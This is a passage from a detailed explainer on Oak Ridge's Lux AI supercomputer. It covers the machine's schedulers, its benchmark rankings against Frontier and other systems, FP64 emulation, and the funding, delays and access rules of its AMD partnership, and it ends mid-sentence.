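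The contents list of OLCF's Lux user guide includes HIP, RCCL and the ROCm profiler, as well as MPI and OpenMP, two older standards that many simulation programs rely on. A separate chapter explains how to run AMD's ready-made AI containers on Lux, each of which packages a program with the other software it needs. OLCF added this chapter after the October version of the documentation.

With hundreds of servers and many users, something has to decide which program runs where. Lux has two such schedulers, Slurm and Kubernetes.

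Slurm is common in supercomputing centres. A user submits a job and states how many nodes it needs and for how long. According to the University of Virginia's guide, Slurm queues the job, then schedules its start and assigns its nodes under the centre's rules. When the job finishes or its time runs out, the nodes become free for other jobs.

Slurm suits large training runs because it waits until enough nodes are free, then starts the program on all of them together. A team might need 400 nodes, or 3,200 GPUs, for twelve hours. The program can't start with 250 nodes and add the others later, because every GPU has its own share of the work and they all have to exchange results at each step. A climate simulation that divides the atmosphere among hundreds of nodes also needs them all at once.

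Kubernetes comes from cloud computing, where programs often have to run indefinitely. Its basic unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, tells its users to think of a pod as a compute job without a built-in time limit. The user describes what should be running and how many GPUs it needs, and Kubernetes finds room for it. If a pod crashes, Kubernetes can start a replacement. A "service" gives users a fixed address that keeps working when the pod behind it changes.

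Suppose a laboratory has a microscope that produces images all day, and a model on Lux checks each one and suggests what to look at next. The model may need only a few GPUs, but it has to respond within seconds whenever an image arrives. As a Slurm job, it might wait hours to start and would stop when it reached its time limit. Kubernetes can keep it running for weeks. StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* mentions similar plans, including persistent AI services, links to automated laboratories and digital twins (simulations that researchers update with data from a real object).

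Both schedulers draw on the same servers. OLCF says it will adjust each one's share to demand, and warns that even a "full system" job may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs if some nodes are reserved for persistent services. Running continuously, 508 servers would provide about 4.45 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server for one hour), but OLCF plans to offer 3.5 million. The remaining fifth, equivalent to more than 100 servers, presumably covers maintenance, nodes that stand idle while Slurm collects enough of them for a large job, and perhaps some of the persistent services.

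ORNL announced in October 2025 that Lux would use Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, a commercial cloud platform. Lockwood writes that all references to Oracle "were quietly dropped around early 2026", and OLCF's current description of Lux doesn't mention the company.

### Lux and Frontier

Lux and its neighbour Frontier both combine AMD chips with HPE servers, but in very different proportions.

The TOP500 list counts 9,066,176 cores in Frontier, including the GPUs' compute units, the blocks that do the arithmetic. Frontier's GPU, the MI250X, has two dies with 110 compute units each, according to the University of Tartu's *LUMI's Full System Architecture Revealed* (2021), which describes a Finnish machine with the same GPU. A node with one 64-core CPU and four of these GPUs therefore counts as 944 cores, and Frontier's total corresponds to exactly 9,604 such nodes.

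| | Lux | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | MI355X | MI250X |
| Nodes | about 508 | 9,604 |
| GPUs | about 4,064 | 38,416 |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Total GPU memory | about 1.2 PB | about 4.9 PB |
| Network | Ultra Ethernet | Slingshot |
| Network speed per GPU | 400 gigabits/s | 200 gigabits/s |
| Peak FP64 speed | 317 petaflops | 2,056 petaflops |
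| Peak FP8 speed | 20 exaflops | no FP8 circuits |

(The network speed for Frontier assumes the same arrangement as in the Finnish machine, LUMI, with four 200-gigabit cards for four GPUs.)

Lux has about a tenth as many GPUs as Frontier and 15 percent of its peak FP64 speed, but 24 percent of its GPU memory and 26 percent of its total memory bandwidth. AMD and HPE thus increased memory and bandwidth per GPU more than FP64 speed per GPU. The 70-billion-parameter training example would need at least nine GPUs on Frontier, spread across three nodes with a lot of traffic between them, but only half a node on Lux.

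The largest difference is in the short number formats. The MI250X can speed up AI work with 16-bit numbers, and OLCF's guide to Frontier explains how to use them, but it has no circuits for FP8 or FP4. Lux can do 64 operations in FP8, or about 126 in FP4, in the time it takes for one in FP64. That is the main reason to call Lux an AI cluster. Its network cards and its support for permanent services point the same way, although neither would be useless for simulation. (OLCF's page on Lux now mostly writes "SI" where OLCF had "AI" in June, with no change in the specifications.)

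Lux can still run simulations, and its 317 petaflops in FP64 is far more than most machines on the list have. AMD presents combining simulation and AI as a main purpose of the design. But a researcher with a very large FP64 calculation would usually do better on Frontier.

Lux and Frontier can also divide work between them because they share Orion, a file system with a capacity of over 600 petabytes. Orion uses Lustre, software that can spread a large file over many storage servers so that thousands of processors can read different parts of it at once. A team with time on both machines could run thousands of fusion simulations on Frontier, save the results to Orion, and then train a model on Lux to predict the outcome of new simulations in a fraction of the time. The team wouldn't have to copy petabytes of data between the machines first.

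## What a rank of 14 says about Lux

Lux reached 220.79 petaflops on HPL, or 70 percent of the 317 petaflops that OLCF gives as its peak. Leonardo, an Italian machine, ranks one place higher with 241.2 petaflops, and HANGANG ranks two places higher with 342.6. Lux would have to be over 9 percent faster to pass Leonardo and 55 percent faster to pass HANGANG. Most of the list is far slower than Lux. ServerNews reported that fiftieth place required 55.81 petaflops in November, about a quarter of Lux's score.

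### Efficiency and speed per GPU

A machine's HPL efficiency is its Rmax divided by its Rpeak. Lux's efficiency is 70 percent, which is better than Frontier's 66 or El Capitan's 64. The table compares Lux with four other recent machines that have eight GPUs per server. Three of them use the same HPE server as Lux, and the Cambridge machine uses a Dell server with the same GPU.

| Machine | GPU | Number of GPUs | Rmax (petaflops) | Rpeak (petaflops) | Efficiency | HPL speed per GPU (teraflops) |
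|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | AMD MI355X | about 4,064 | 220.79 | 317 | 70% | 54 |
| University of Cambridge | AMD MI355X | 576 | 34.77 | 46.16 | 75% | 60 |
| NHN Cloud | Nvidia B200 | 4,096 | 137.40 | 156.48 | 88% | 34 |
| National Supercomputing Centre Singapore | Nvidia H200 | 1,536 | 66.40 | 105.98 | 63% | 43 |
| Unnamed research institute | Nvidia H200 | 512 | 23.78 | 26.57 | 90% | 46 |

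The GPU count for each of the other four machines follows from its core count, as Frontier's does. A server at NHN Cloud, a South Korean company, has two 36-core CPUs and eight GPUs with 148 compute units each, for a total of 1,256 cores. TOP500 lists 643,072 cores for the machine, the number in exactly 512 such servers.

The two H200 machines have efficiencies of 63 and 90 percent, but their measured speeds per GPU differ by only 7 percent, so efficiency can be a poor guide to speed. Nearly all of the efficiency gap comes from the theoretical peak, Rpeak. The Rpeak figures in TOP500 (2026) work out at 69 teraflops per GPU for Singapore's machine and 52 for the research institute's, although both use the same chip. The submitters probably assumed different clock speeds. TOP500 warns that it calculates Rpeak from advertised clock rates, and that anyone comparing efficiencies should allow for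 chips that run faster than advertised.

NHN Cloud's machine is also more efficient than Lux, but Lux is 61 percent faster with slightly fewer GPUs. The B200 has about half the FP64 peak of the MI355X, and a slower chip is easier to keep busy because the memory and network have more time to deliver data.

The fairest comparison is with Cambridge's machine, which TOP500 ranked 68th in June. Lux gets about 10 percent less performance from each MI355X than that machine does. The Cambridge machine's Rpeak is 80 teraflops per GPU, two more than OLCF gives for the chip, presumably because the figure includes the CPUs. If TOP500 calculates Lux's Rpeak the same way, Lux's efficiency is closer to 68 percent.

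### Where the other 30 percent goes

Some of the loss occurs inside each chip. Multiplying matrices at full speed draws so much power that a GPU often has to lower its clock speed to stay within its power limit, and the theoretical peak does not include this slowdown.

The rest is mostly time the GPUs spend waiting. HPL works through the matrix in narrow bands of columns. Before the machine can update the rest of the matrix, a few GPUs have to eliminate the next band, searching each column for the largest coefficient. This involves little arithmetic but many short messages. Those GPUs then send the finished band to the others, and the servers swap rows with each other.

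Programs can hide much of this delay by preparing the next band while most GPUs are still working on the previous update. This works well at the start, when each update is very large. But toward the end, the remaining matrix is so small that the update finishes before the next band is ready.

A larger problem helps because the machine spends more of the run on big updates. Cambridge's machine, for example, got its score with 4,644,864 unknowns but reached only half that speed with 3,091,200, a matrix that takes up 44 percent as much memory. Lux has room for a much larger problem. A matrix that filled its 1.1 petabytes of GPU memory would have about 11.7 million unknowns, and at 220.79 petaflops the run would take around 80 minutes.

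But Lux also has seven times as many GPUs to coordinate as the Cambridge machine, and it connects them with Ultra Ethernet, while Cambridge uses InfiniBand. One pair of machines isn't enough to separate the effect of size from the effect of the network. Lux is new, too, and operators often improve a machine's score after it joins the list. Frontier entered in 2022 with 1.102 exaflops and now has 1.353.

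### Does HPL understate an AI machine?

Lux's operators describe it as a machine for AI as well as simulation, and there is a simple argument that its rank understates what it can do:

1. HPL counts only FP64 arithmetic.
2. AI training and inference mostly use shorter formats, such as FP8 and FP4.
3. Lux's theoretical peak is 64 times as high in FP8 as in FP64.

The benchmark's rules guarantee the first premise. The second is broadly right, though training programs usually keep some numbers in longer formats, such as a more precise copy of each parameter. The third follows from OLCF's specifications.

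However, a rank compares machines, so HPL understates Lux's rank only if Lux gains more from lower-precision formats than the machines ranked near it do.

Frontier gains less from lower precision because its GPUs have no FP8 circuits. They peak at 383 teraflops each in 16-bit formats, or 14.7 exaflops for the whole machine. Lux peaks at 20 exaflops in FP8, over a third more, although its HPL score is only a sixth of Frontier's. Lux could therefore be faster than Frontier for a model that trains well in FP8, despite its lower HPL ranking.

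NHN Cloud's machine gains more from FP8 than Lux does. A B200 can do about 4.5 petaflops in FP8, nearly 120 times its FP64 rate. With 4,096 of them, the machine has an FP8 peak of about 18.4 exaflops, 9 percent below Lux's, while its HPL score is 38 percent below. HPL therefore understates Lux's performance relative to an older scientific machine and overstates it relative to an Nvidia cluster of the same size.

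All of these are peak speeds, and real programs fall well short of them. Large training runs often reach less than half of a chip's peak because GPUs wait for memory and for each other. Many national laboratory simulations still need FP64, and HPL at least measures speed in that format.

Two other benchmarks, HPL-MxP and HPCG, measure some of what HPL leaves out. The table, drawn from TOP500 and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), shows June scores for machines that do well on at least one of them.

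| Machine | HPL (petaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 7.92 | 22.00 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 16.7 | 17.41 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 11.4 | 14.05 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 11.6 | 5.61 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,000 | 7.92 | not submitted |
| HPC7 | 572 | 4.3 | 5.95 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 2.0 | 16.00 |
| LUMI | 380 | 2.35 | 4.59 |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.3 | 3.76 |

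OLCF's page on Lux has no result for either benchmark, but scores from similar machines allow a rough estimate.

### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP does its factorisation in a low-precision number format. The resulting answer is too inaccurate, so the program corrects it in several rounds, a method called iterative refinement.

It is easiest to see with one equation, 7x = 3. Suppose the low-precision hardware can only work out that 1/7 is about 0.14.

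- The first answer is 3 × 0.14 = 0.42.
- In full precision, 7 × 0.42 is 2.94, which is 0.06 too little.
- The correction is 0.06 × 0.14 = 0.0084, so the second answer is 0.4284.
- Another round gives 0.428568. The exact answer is 0.428571...

Each round makes the error 50 times smaller, even though the program keeps using 0.14 for 1/7. In the benchmark, the low-precision L and U take the place of 0.14. The program multiplies the original matrix A by its current answer in FP64, subtracts the result from b, and uses L and U to calculate a correction from the difference. (Actual programs use a more elaborate version that can work with less accurate factors.) Each correction takes little time because it needs only about n² operations.

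The score is again (2/3)n³ divided by the running time, as if the machine had done all the work in FP64. HPL-MxP is also easier because its matrix has such large numbers on the diagonal that the program doesn't need pivoting. The GPUs therefore avoid the searches and row swaps that slow HPL down.

CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, is the best guide to what Lux might score. Its core count corresponds to 4,088 B200 GPUs, and Lux has almost the same number of GPUs. CHIE-4 reached 3.3 exaflops, 24.4 times its HPL score. That was the largest speedup among the leading machines, compared with 8.4 for Frontier.

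CHIE-4's HPL-MxP score, however, is less than a fifth of its FP8 peak, while Frontier's is over three quarters of its 16-bit peak. A B200 finishes its low-precision arithmetic so quickly that memory access, network communication and the remaining high-precision work take up most of the run. CHIE-4's score is less than a third of Frontier's.

If Lux did about as well as CHIE-4, it would have been seventh or eighth on the June ranking. It would be well above its HPL rank but still far behind Frontier, despite having a higher FP8 peak. This estimate could be off by a lot because AMD's software for this benchmark may be better or worse than Nvidia's.

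HPL-MxP tests whether a machine can use its low-precision circuits together on one large problem. It doesn't measure how fast the machine can read training data or answer users' requests, so it is not an AI benchmark either.

### HPCG

The High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) is closer to what many simulations do. To simulate heat in a block of metal, for example, a program divides the block into a grid of points, and the temperature at each point depends directly on only the neighboring points. This again gives a system of linear equations, but a sparse one, in which nearly every coefficient is zero.

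HPCG solves equations on a three-dimensional grid, with one equation per point. Each equation has up to 27 nonzero coefficients, one for the point itself and 26 for its neighbours. With a billion points, the matrix has 10^18 entries, of which at most 27 billion are nonzero. Elimination would turn many of the zeros into nonzero numbers, so HPCG instead starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. In each step, it multiplies the matrix by a column of numbers, works out how far the current answer is from satisfying the equations, and picks a direction for the next correction that won't undo the earlier ones.

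The GPU uses each coefficient for only one multiplication and one addition. It has to fetch eight bytes for the coefficient and typically four more for its position in the matrix, so it does two operations per 12 bytes. An MI355X's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second therefore limits it to about 1.3 teraflops on this work, or 1.7 percent of its FP64 peak.

El Capitan's HPCG score is about 1 percent of its HPL score. For Fugaku, the figure is 3.6 percent because its processors have unusually high memory bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. Fugaku ranks third on HPCG but ninth on HPL, while LineShine leads both rankings. *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) reports the same scores for LineShine and El Capitan in November as in June.

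Since memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, one can estimate Lux's score from its 4,064 GPUs, which together read 32.5 petabytes per second.

| If Lux used its bandwidth as well as | Bytes per operation | Lux's HPCG score would be |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 8.7 | 3.7 petaflops |
| LUMI | 8.1 | 4.0 petaflops |
| the H200 machine in Singapore | 6.6 | 4.9 petaflops |

HANGANG was eighth in November with 4.29 petaflops, according to 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Lux would therefore have been between seventh and tenth, provided no other newcomer did better. So HPL seems to understate Lux for this type of simulation too, because AMD gave the MI355X a lot of bandwidth relative to its FP64 speed, a reason unrelated to AI.

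### The Green500

The leader of the June Green500, the French machine KAIROS, did 73.3 gigaflops per watt on HPL. El Capitan did 60.9 and Frontier 55.0.

The top three systems share one design, and TOP500 attributes their order to size, with smaller systems doing better. KAIROS is the smallest and ranks first, but Levante in Germany ranks third even though it is smaller than second-place ROMEO-2025 in France. Size does seem to matter over a wider range. JUPITER Booster, which uses the same type of chip and is more than 300 times as fast as KAIROS, does only 63.3 gigaflops per watt.

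Lux would probably rank much lower on energy efficiency. AMD rates the MI355X at up to 1,400 watts, and each one in Lux does about 54 teraflops on HPL. If the GPUs ran at their limit, they would deliver 39 gigaflops per watt, before counting the power used by the CPUs, the network and the rest of the system. They may draw less during HPL, but probably not enough less for Lux to approach the leaders.

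The Green500 has the same bias toward FP64 as the TOP500, so a GPU that devotes most of its circuits to FP8 will look inefficient on both. A low rank therefore doesn't mean Lux wastes electricity. The June top ten all used Nvidia's Hopper generation or AMD's MI300A rather than the newer B200 or MI355X.

### Why newer chips have less FP64

AMD specified 163 teraflops of FP64 matrix multiplication for the MI300X, which came out in 2023, but only 79 for the MI355X, which came out two years later. FP8 speed roughly doubled over the same period. Nvidia cut FP64 speed further, from a peak of 67 teraflops in the H200 to about 40 in the B200 and a little over one in the B300, a later version for AI.

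A cluster with as many B300 chips as Lux has GPUs would have an FP64 peak of about 5 petaflops. That might be enough to place it in the lower half of the TOP500, but it would be faster than Lux in FP4.

The chipmakers' reason is mostly commercial. Companies that train and run AI models buy far more chips than supercomputing centres do, and they have little use for FP64.

There is also a technical defence, because memory bandwidth limits programs like HPCG so severely that even the B300 has nearly enough FP64 speed for them.

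But many calculations in quantum chemistry and materials science multiply large dense matrices, and they can use nearly all the FP64 speed a chip offers. For researchers in these fields, a B300 would be a huge step backwards from an H200. The MI355X has half the FP64 matrix speed of the MI300X on paper, but about the same speed for other FP64 arithmetic and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, so whether it is an improvement depends on the program.

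### Emulating FP64

Programmers can also build an FP64 multiplication out of many low-precision ones. The best-known method for matrices is the Ozaki scheme.

The idea is the same as in long multiplication. Someone who can only multiply single digits can still work out 47 × 36 by splitting both numbers:

- 4 × 3 = 12 hundreds
- 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 tens
- 7 × 6 = 42 ones

This adds up to 1,692. The Ozaki scheme splits every entry of a matrix into slices the same way, producing several matrices of short numbers. The GPU multiplies these with its fast 8-bit circuits, and the program shifts the results into place and adds them.

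An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, and a slice in an 8-bit integer can hold seven of them plus a sign, so each number needs eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 matrix multiplications. The program can skip those that affect only digits beyond FP64's precision, which leaves 36.

The MI355X can do about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. Dividing that by 36 gives at most 139 teraflops of emulated FP64, compared with 79 teraflops from the chip's FP64 circuits. For the B200, the same calculation gives about 125 teraflops, over three times what its FP64 circuits can do.

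A newer version of the scheme needs fewer multiplications because it works with remainders. Take 47 × 36 again, and suppose the program wants only the remainders after division by 11, 13 and 17. It can replace 47 and 36 by their own remainders first, so all the multiplications are small:

| Divisor | Remainder of 47 | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
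| 13 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 17 | 13 | 2 | 9 |

The only number from 0 to 2,430 that leaves remainders of 9, 2 and 9 when divided by 11, 13 and 17 is 1,692. The range stops there because 11 × 13 × 17 = 2,431. The calculation took three small multiplications instead of four.

The saving is larger for long numbers. The exact product of two 53-bit numbers has up to 106 bits, and summing a few thousand such products requires about 12 more. Each 8-bit divisor contributes nearly eight bits, so about 15 divisors are enough, and each requires one matrix multiplication. That raises the ceiling for the MI355X to about 333 teraflops, more than four times its native speed.

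Real gains are smaller than these upper limits because splitting the numbers and reassembling the results takes time and memory bandwidth. Operations on small matrices may not get faster.

The accuracy of the Ozaki scheme depends on the data. An FP64 number has its own exponent, so a very small number is stored as precisely as a very large one. In the Ozaki scheme, all the numbers in a row or column share one scale. With eight slices, an entry a million times smaller than the largest in its row keeps only about 36 of its 53 bits. The lost bits don't matter if the large entries dominate the result, but they can matter if the large entries cancel each other out. More slices restore the lost bits but require more multiplications, 66 for eleven slices instead of 36 for eight. If the range of the numbers isn't known in advance, a program has to check it first or use more slices than it probably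 needs.

Emulation also helps only with dense matrix multiplication. Sparse simulations like HPCG do most of their work on individual numbers just fetched from memory, and splitting these into slices would only add work.

HPL, however, would suit emulation very well. It mostly multiplies dense blocks, and its coefficients all start in a narrow range, so few slices would be wasted. If TOP500 lifted its ban on emulation, Nvidia's newest machines could rise by many places without any change in hardware. Lux would gain less because its FP64 circuits are faster to begin with.

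Nvidia has added emulation to its matrix library, while AMD plans to build more FP64 into hardware for its scientific customers. Discovery, a larger machine that AMD and HPE are building for Oak Ridge, will use AMD's MI430X GPU, according to Jon Peddie Research. AMD promises Discovery will have "full native FP64 precision", where "native" means that the chip's own circuits do the arithmetic. The MI430X would give laboratories an alternative to chips like the MI355X, which AMD designed mainly for AI.

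## Who pays for Lux and who may use it

On 27 October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. HPE builds both with AMD chips. Discovery, the larger successor to Frontier, is an ordinary government purchase due in 2028, while Lux is a partnership in which AMD provided part of the investment and gets part of the machine's time.

### The $1 billion

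The $1 billion reported in most news stories covers both machines. AMD (2025) described the money as a combination of private and public funding, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) gives the total as "more than $1 billion". Neither announcement divides the sum between the two machines or between the government and the companies.

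The fullest account of the split comes from an unnamed department official in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The official said the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and capital spending, and both sides would share the computing power.

This can't be quite right for both machines. The official was probably describing Lux, because in an ordinary purchase the government pays for the computer and has no reason to share it with the supplier. Even for Lux, the department says both sides are investing. The department's contribution could be cash, or mainly the building, electricity and staff.

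Electricity is one of the costs of hosting Lux. If all its GPUs ran at their limit of 1,400 watts each, they would draw about 5.6 megawatts, which would cost around $3 million a year at an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That excludes cooling and everything else in the servers. The hardware costs far more, so it matters a great deal whether the department also paid for some of the chips.

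Marshall asked the Department of Energy how much of the $1 billion it would cover and got no reply (*DOE inks $1B supercomputer deal to shape energy sector*, 2025). The announcements also don't specify who owns the hardware or how long AMD may use it.

Lux's share of the $1 billion is at most about $400 million if Discovery costs at least as much as Frontier, whose contract was worth over $600 million when the department announced it in 2019. It may be much lower, since Lux has about a tenth as many GPUs as Frontier.

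### Discovery

Discovery will use HPE's Cray GX5000 design, with AMD's sixth-generation EPYC CPUs and MI430X GPUs. According to Electronics360's *Lux and Discovery signal DOE’s shift to AI-native supercomputing* (2025), each MI430X will have 432 GB of memory and read it at 19.6 terabytes per second. That is 1.5 times the memory and almost 2.5 times the bandwidth of the MI355X in Lux. Simulations that spend most of their time fetching data should speed up on each GPU by nearly as much as the bandwidth increases.

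AMD says that Discovery will deliver more than Frontier for a similar energy cost, and that programs written for Frontier will be easy to move to it. But there is no official estimate of its speed. Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters that he expected enormous gains but couldn't predict their size.

Discovery will also have new storage, with one Lustre file system like Orion and another file system based on DAOS, software that stores data as separate objects instead of files in a tree of folders. DAOS helps AI training programs, which often read millions of small items in random order.

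Oak Ridge expects delivery in 2028 and the first regular users in 2029. Preparations have already begun because adapting a large simulation program can take years. OLCF held a closed workshop at its June 2026 user meeting for the first nine projects that will run on the machine (OLCF, 2026).

### How Lux differs from an ordinary purchase

In an ordinary procurement, a laboratory publishes its requirements, vendors submit bids, and the laboratory negotiates a contract with the winner, often years before the chips exist. The laboratory tests the finished machine before accepting it, and then decides who uses it.

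| | Lux | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Type of deal | Partnership with co-investment | Competitive procurement |
| Lead company | AMD | HPE |
| Builder | HPE | HPE |
| GPU | MI355X, on the market since June 2025 | MI430X, still in development at the announcement |
| First promised date | Early 2026 | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |

The lead companies are those OLCF named in its announcement. Chipmakers rarely lead, and on Frontier, AMD was a supplier to the company that built the machine.

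The department's main argument for the new model is that co-investment can cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". Lux appeared on the TOP500 a little over a year after it was announced, while Discovery will need more than two years just to reach delivery.

However, much of this difference probably comes from the hardware and size of the two machines, not the contract. Lux has only about 500 standard HPE servers, with a GPU that AMD was already selling. Discovery has to wait for new chips and will be far larger. An ordinary purchase of 500 servers already on the market would also have been faster than Discovery, though perhaps not as fast as Lux.

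The second argument is that the department gets a machine without paying for all of it. Whether this is a good deal depends on how the cost was split, which is undisclosed. The Genesis Mission, the department's AI research programme, receives half of the time on Lux. If AMD paid for more than half of the machine, the public got its share at a discount. If AMD paid for only a tenth, the department would have done better to buy a smaller cluster and keep all of it.

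In the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Lux "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships" and Discovery "part of a competitive procurement process". The department doesn't say whether it invited other companies to bid for Lux. Without competing bids, it is hard to know whether Nvidia or another company would have provided more computing for the same public money. This kind of partnership also favours companies rich enough to finance a supercomputer, which don't always have the most suitable chips.

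The lack of an open competition may not matter much for a single mid-sized machine, particularly as other department laboratories are buying Nvidia systems. But the official who spoke to Reuters said the two AMD machines were meant to be the first of many such partnerships. If the department acquires most of its AI computers this way, the lack of competition would be a much more serious problem.

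The other objection is to AMD's use of a machine in a public laboratory. OLCF reserves half of Lux for paid access, the equivalent of 200 servers, or 1,600 GPUs, running all year. It says AMD will use this half for development and testing and offer a portion to partners, but doesn't say how large that portion is.

AMD has a commercial interest in what runs on Lux. In July 2026, it invited researchers with funded projects to bring their models and data to the company so it could help them prepare for Lux and "build repeatable success stories". The projects that best show off AMD's chips may not be the ones with the most scientific value.

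Still, AMD's testing could also benefit the scientists. Some software faults appear only when thousands of GPUs work together, and few companies have a spare cluster of that size to look for them. Improvements to ROCm would also help users of Frontier and later Discovery. The objection applies only to the paid half, since AMD has no announced claim on the Genesis Mission's time.

### A late arrival

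Most of the October 2025 announcements gave early 2026 as the date for Lux, and Reuters reported that it would come online within six months, or by late April. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Reuters that it was the fastest deployment of a computer this size that she had seen, although Lux was not yet online.

The deadline passed. In early June, OLCF was still describing Lux to its users as a future system. AMD said in a July statement, carried on the 28th in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026), that funded projects were expected to start in October. AMD also described the machine as under construction in its photo captions.

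Lux must have been running by 1 November, the installation deadline for the November list, so it was three to six months later than the six-month timeline Reuters reported. Neither AMD nor the department gave a reason in these announcements. Delays of this length are common for large computers, but this one weakens the case for the new model, which is based mostly on speed.

The Oak Ridge news release of 16 November, as distributed by Targeted News Service, nevertheless says that the partners "rapidly deployed" Lux. That is fair in comparison with Discovery but not with the original schedule. (OLCF's page on Lux still has a photo caption from the first announcement, according to which the machine will arrive "within the next six months". Anyone who reads it now could easily conclude that Lux doesn't exist yet.)

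### Oracle

The list of partners changed over time. In October 2025, AMD named itself, Oak Ridge, HPE and Oracle's cloud division as the developers of Lux. Oracle said it would deliver AI infrastructure to support the project. As late as December, Electronics360 expected Lux to have a "hybrid cloud component", which normally means some work or data can move between a local machine and a commercial data centre.

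The November 2026 release credits only Oak Ridge, AMD and HPE. Oracle's part was vague from the beginning. The department's announcement didn't mention Oracle, and AMD's included a disclaimer that the description of Oracle's plans was "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Nobody had said how much Oracle would contribute, so it is impossible to tell whether the project lost any money or computing power because of its absence.

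OLCF operates Lux for the Department of Energy, as it does Frontier. This makes access simpler, because users follow OLCF's rules for accounts, storage and security instead of a cloud provider's.

### What "open" means

Four days after the list came out, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux was live. Only approved projects can run programs on it. Unlike with a commercial cloud service, signing up is not enough to get access, and neither is being a scientist at an American university.

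A project needs node-hours from one of two pools. OLCF divides the planned 3.5 million a year equally between them:

- 1.75 million go to projects in the Genesis Mission.
- 1.75 million are for paid use by AMD and by other public or private partners.

To use the first pool, a researcher must be part of a project that the Genesis Mission supports. OLCF's page on Lux describes no separate route for small academic projects. Frontier has one, called Director's Discretion, and OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* gives a typical award as 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours. A university group with no Genesis funding and no computing budget would therefore have a better chance of getting onto Frontier.

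Once OLCF has approved and activated a project, each member, including the project's leader, must apply for a personal account, because approving the project doesn't create one. Someone who works on two projects needs separate access to each. All users must also accept OLCF's policies on computing, data and security, according to OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* (2025). Projects have to report on their work.

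### Buying time

Paying customers start by writing to OLCF, whose staff then take them through the application. A paid project can begin in any month and last from six months to five years. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours per six months, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. A customer can spend them in very different ways:

- 400 servers (3,200 GPUs) for 18 days come to 172,800 node-hours.
- 40 servers (320 GPUs) for half a year come to about 175,200.
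- The whole machine would use up the purchase in about two weeks.

The 18 days don't have to be consecutive. This is the main attraction for a company that trains a large model now and then, because it can use thousands of GPUs for a few days, study the result for a month and come back. If it rented 320 GPUs for six months, it would get the same number of GPU-hours, but each training run would take ten times as long. OLCF's claim that no other system offers large numbers of GPUs without a long-term reservation seems too strong, since Lux itself requires a six-month commitment.

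The minimum is a tenth of what the paid half provides in a year, or a fifth of what it provides in six months. Lux can therefore serve at most five such customers at a time, and fewer if AMD keeps much of the time for itself. The minimum is also around ten times a typical small award on Frontier in node-hours, and about twenty times in GPU-hours, since a Lux node has twice as many GPUs.

The minimum of 1.4 million GPU-hours is roughly enough to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens of text. If the GPUs reach 30 percent of their FP8 peak, they perform about 7.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. This would be a full-scale commercial training run, and few scientific projects need nearly that much computing.

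OLCF's page lists the price as the department's rate for user facilities, without a dollar figure. This rate is supposed to recover the full cost of use, so that taxpayers don't subsidize private work. The minimum purchase is 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at a rate of $1 per GPU-hour. A small company might afford this if the rate is low, but the minimum would make it hard to buy a little time just to try the machine.

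It is also unclear whether AMD pays the same rate. OLCF describes the whole second half as paid access, which suggests that AMD buys its hours like any other customer. That would give the department a steady income from AMD on top of the initial contribution. But AMD could be receiving the hours in return for its investment, in which case it has in effect paid in advance.

Outsiders can learn little about these arrangements, even from Arena Physica, the first company to announce plans for Lux. On 12 November 2026, it said it would work with AMD on Lux to train its next model, which predicts electromagnetic fields for antenna and chip design. According to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026), Arena has not disclosed its type of access, how much time it will use or what it will pay. Its current model has 350 million parameters, a two-hundredth of the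 70 billion in the example above. Unless the next one is vastly larger, Arena would hardly need a minimum purchase of its own, so it may well be using part of AMD's time.

Lux has 4,032 GPUs in 504 servers, according to OLCF's user guide, as cited by EconoTimes. That is four fewer servers than the 508 estimated from its peak speed.

### What users can keep private

OLCF calls the paid work "proprietary". At the department's user facilities, scientists who intend to publish their results normally don't pay for time there. Proprietary users pay the full cost, and in return they can keep their data and results private and usually own any inventions they make. For example, a carmaker could train a model on Lux with its own crash-test data and never publish the model or the data.

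To protect against intruders, Lux follows the department's Moderate security controls, the same level as Frontier. US government agencies rate their unclassified computer systems as low, moderate or high, according to how much harm a breach could do. Moderate means the harm could be serious but not catastrophic.

OLCF also uses "open" as a technical term, and in that sense Lux is a "moderate" system, not an open one. OLCF keeps the two kinds of system completely separate, with different networks, file systems and login computers, according to a guide by LCLS, an X-ray laser facility in California whose scientists use OLCF's computers. Data on an open system is therefore not automatically available on Lux, but Lux and Frontier can share the Orion file system because both are moderate systems.

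The Moderate level allows programs and data under export control, meaning technology that US law forbids people to share with certain foreigners without a licence. Some reactor designs and advanced chip designs fall into this group. OLCF plans to add a stricter level, Moderate-Enhanced, for two further kinds of data:

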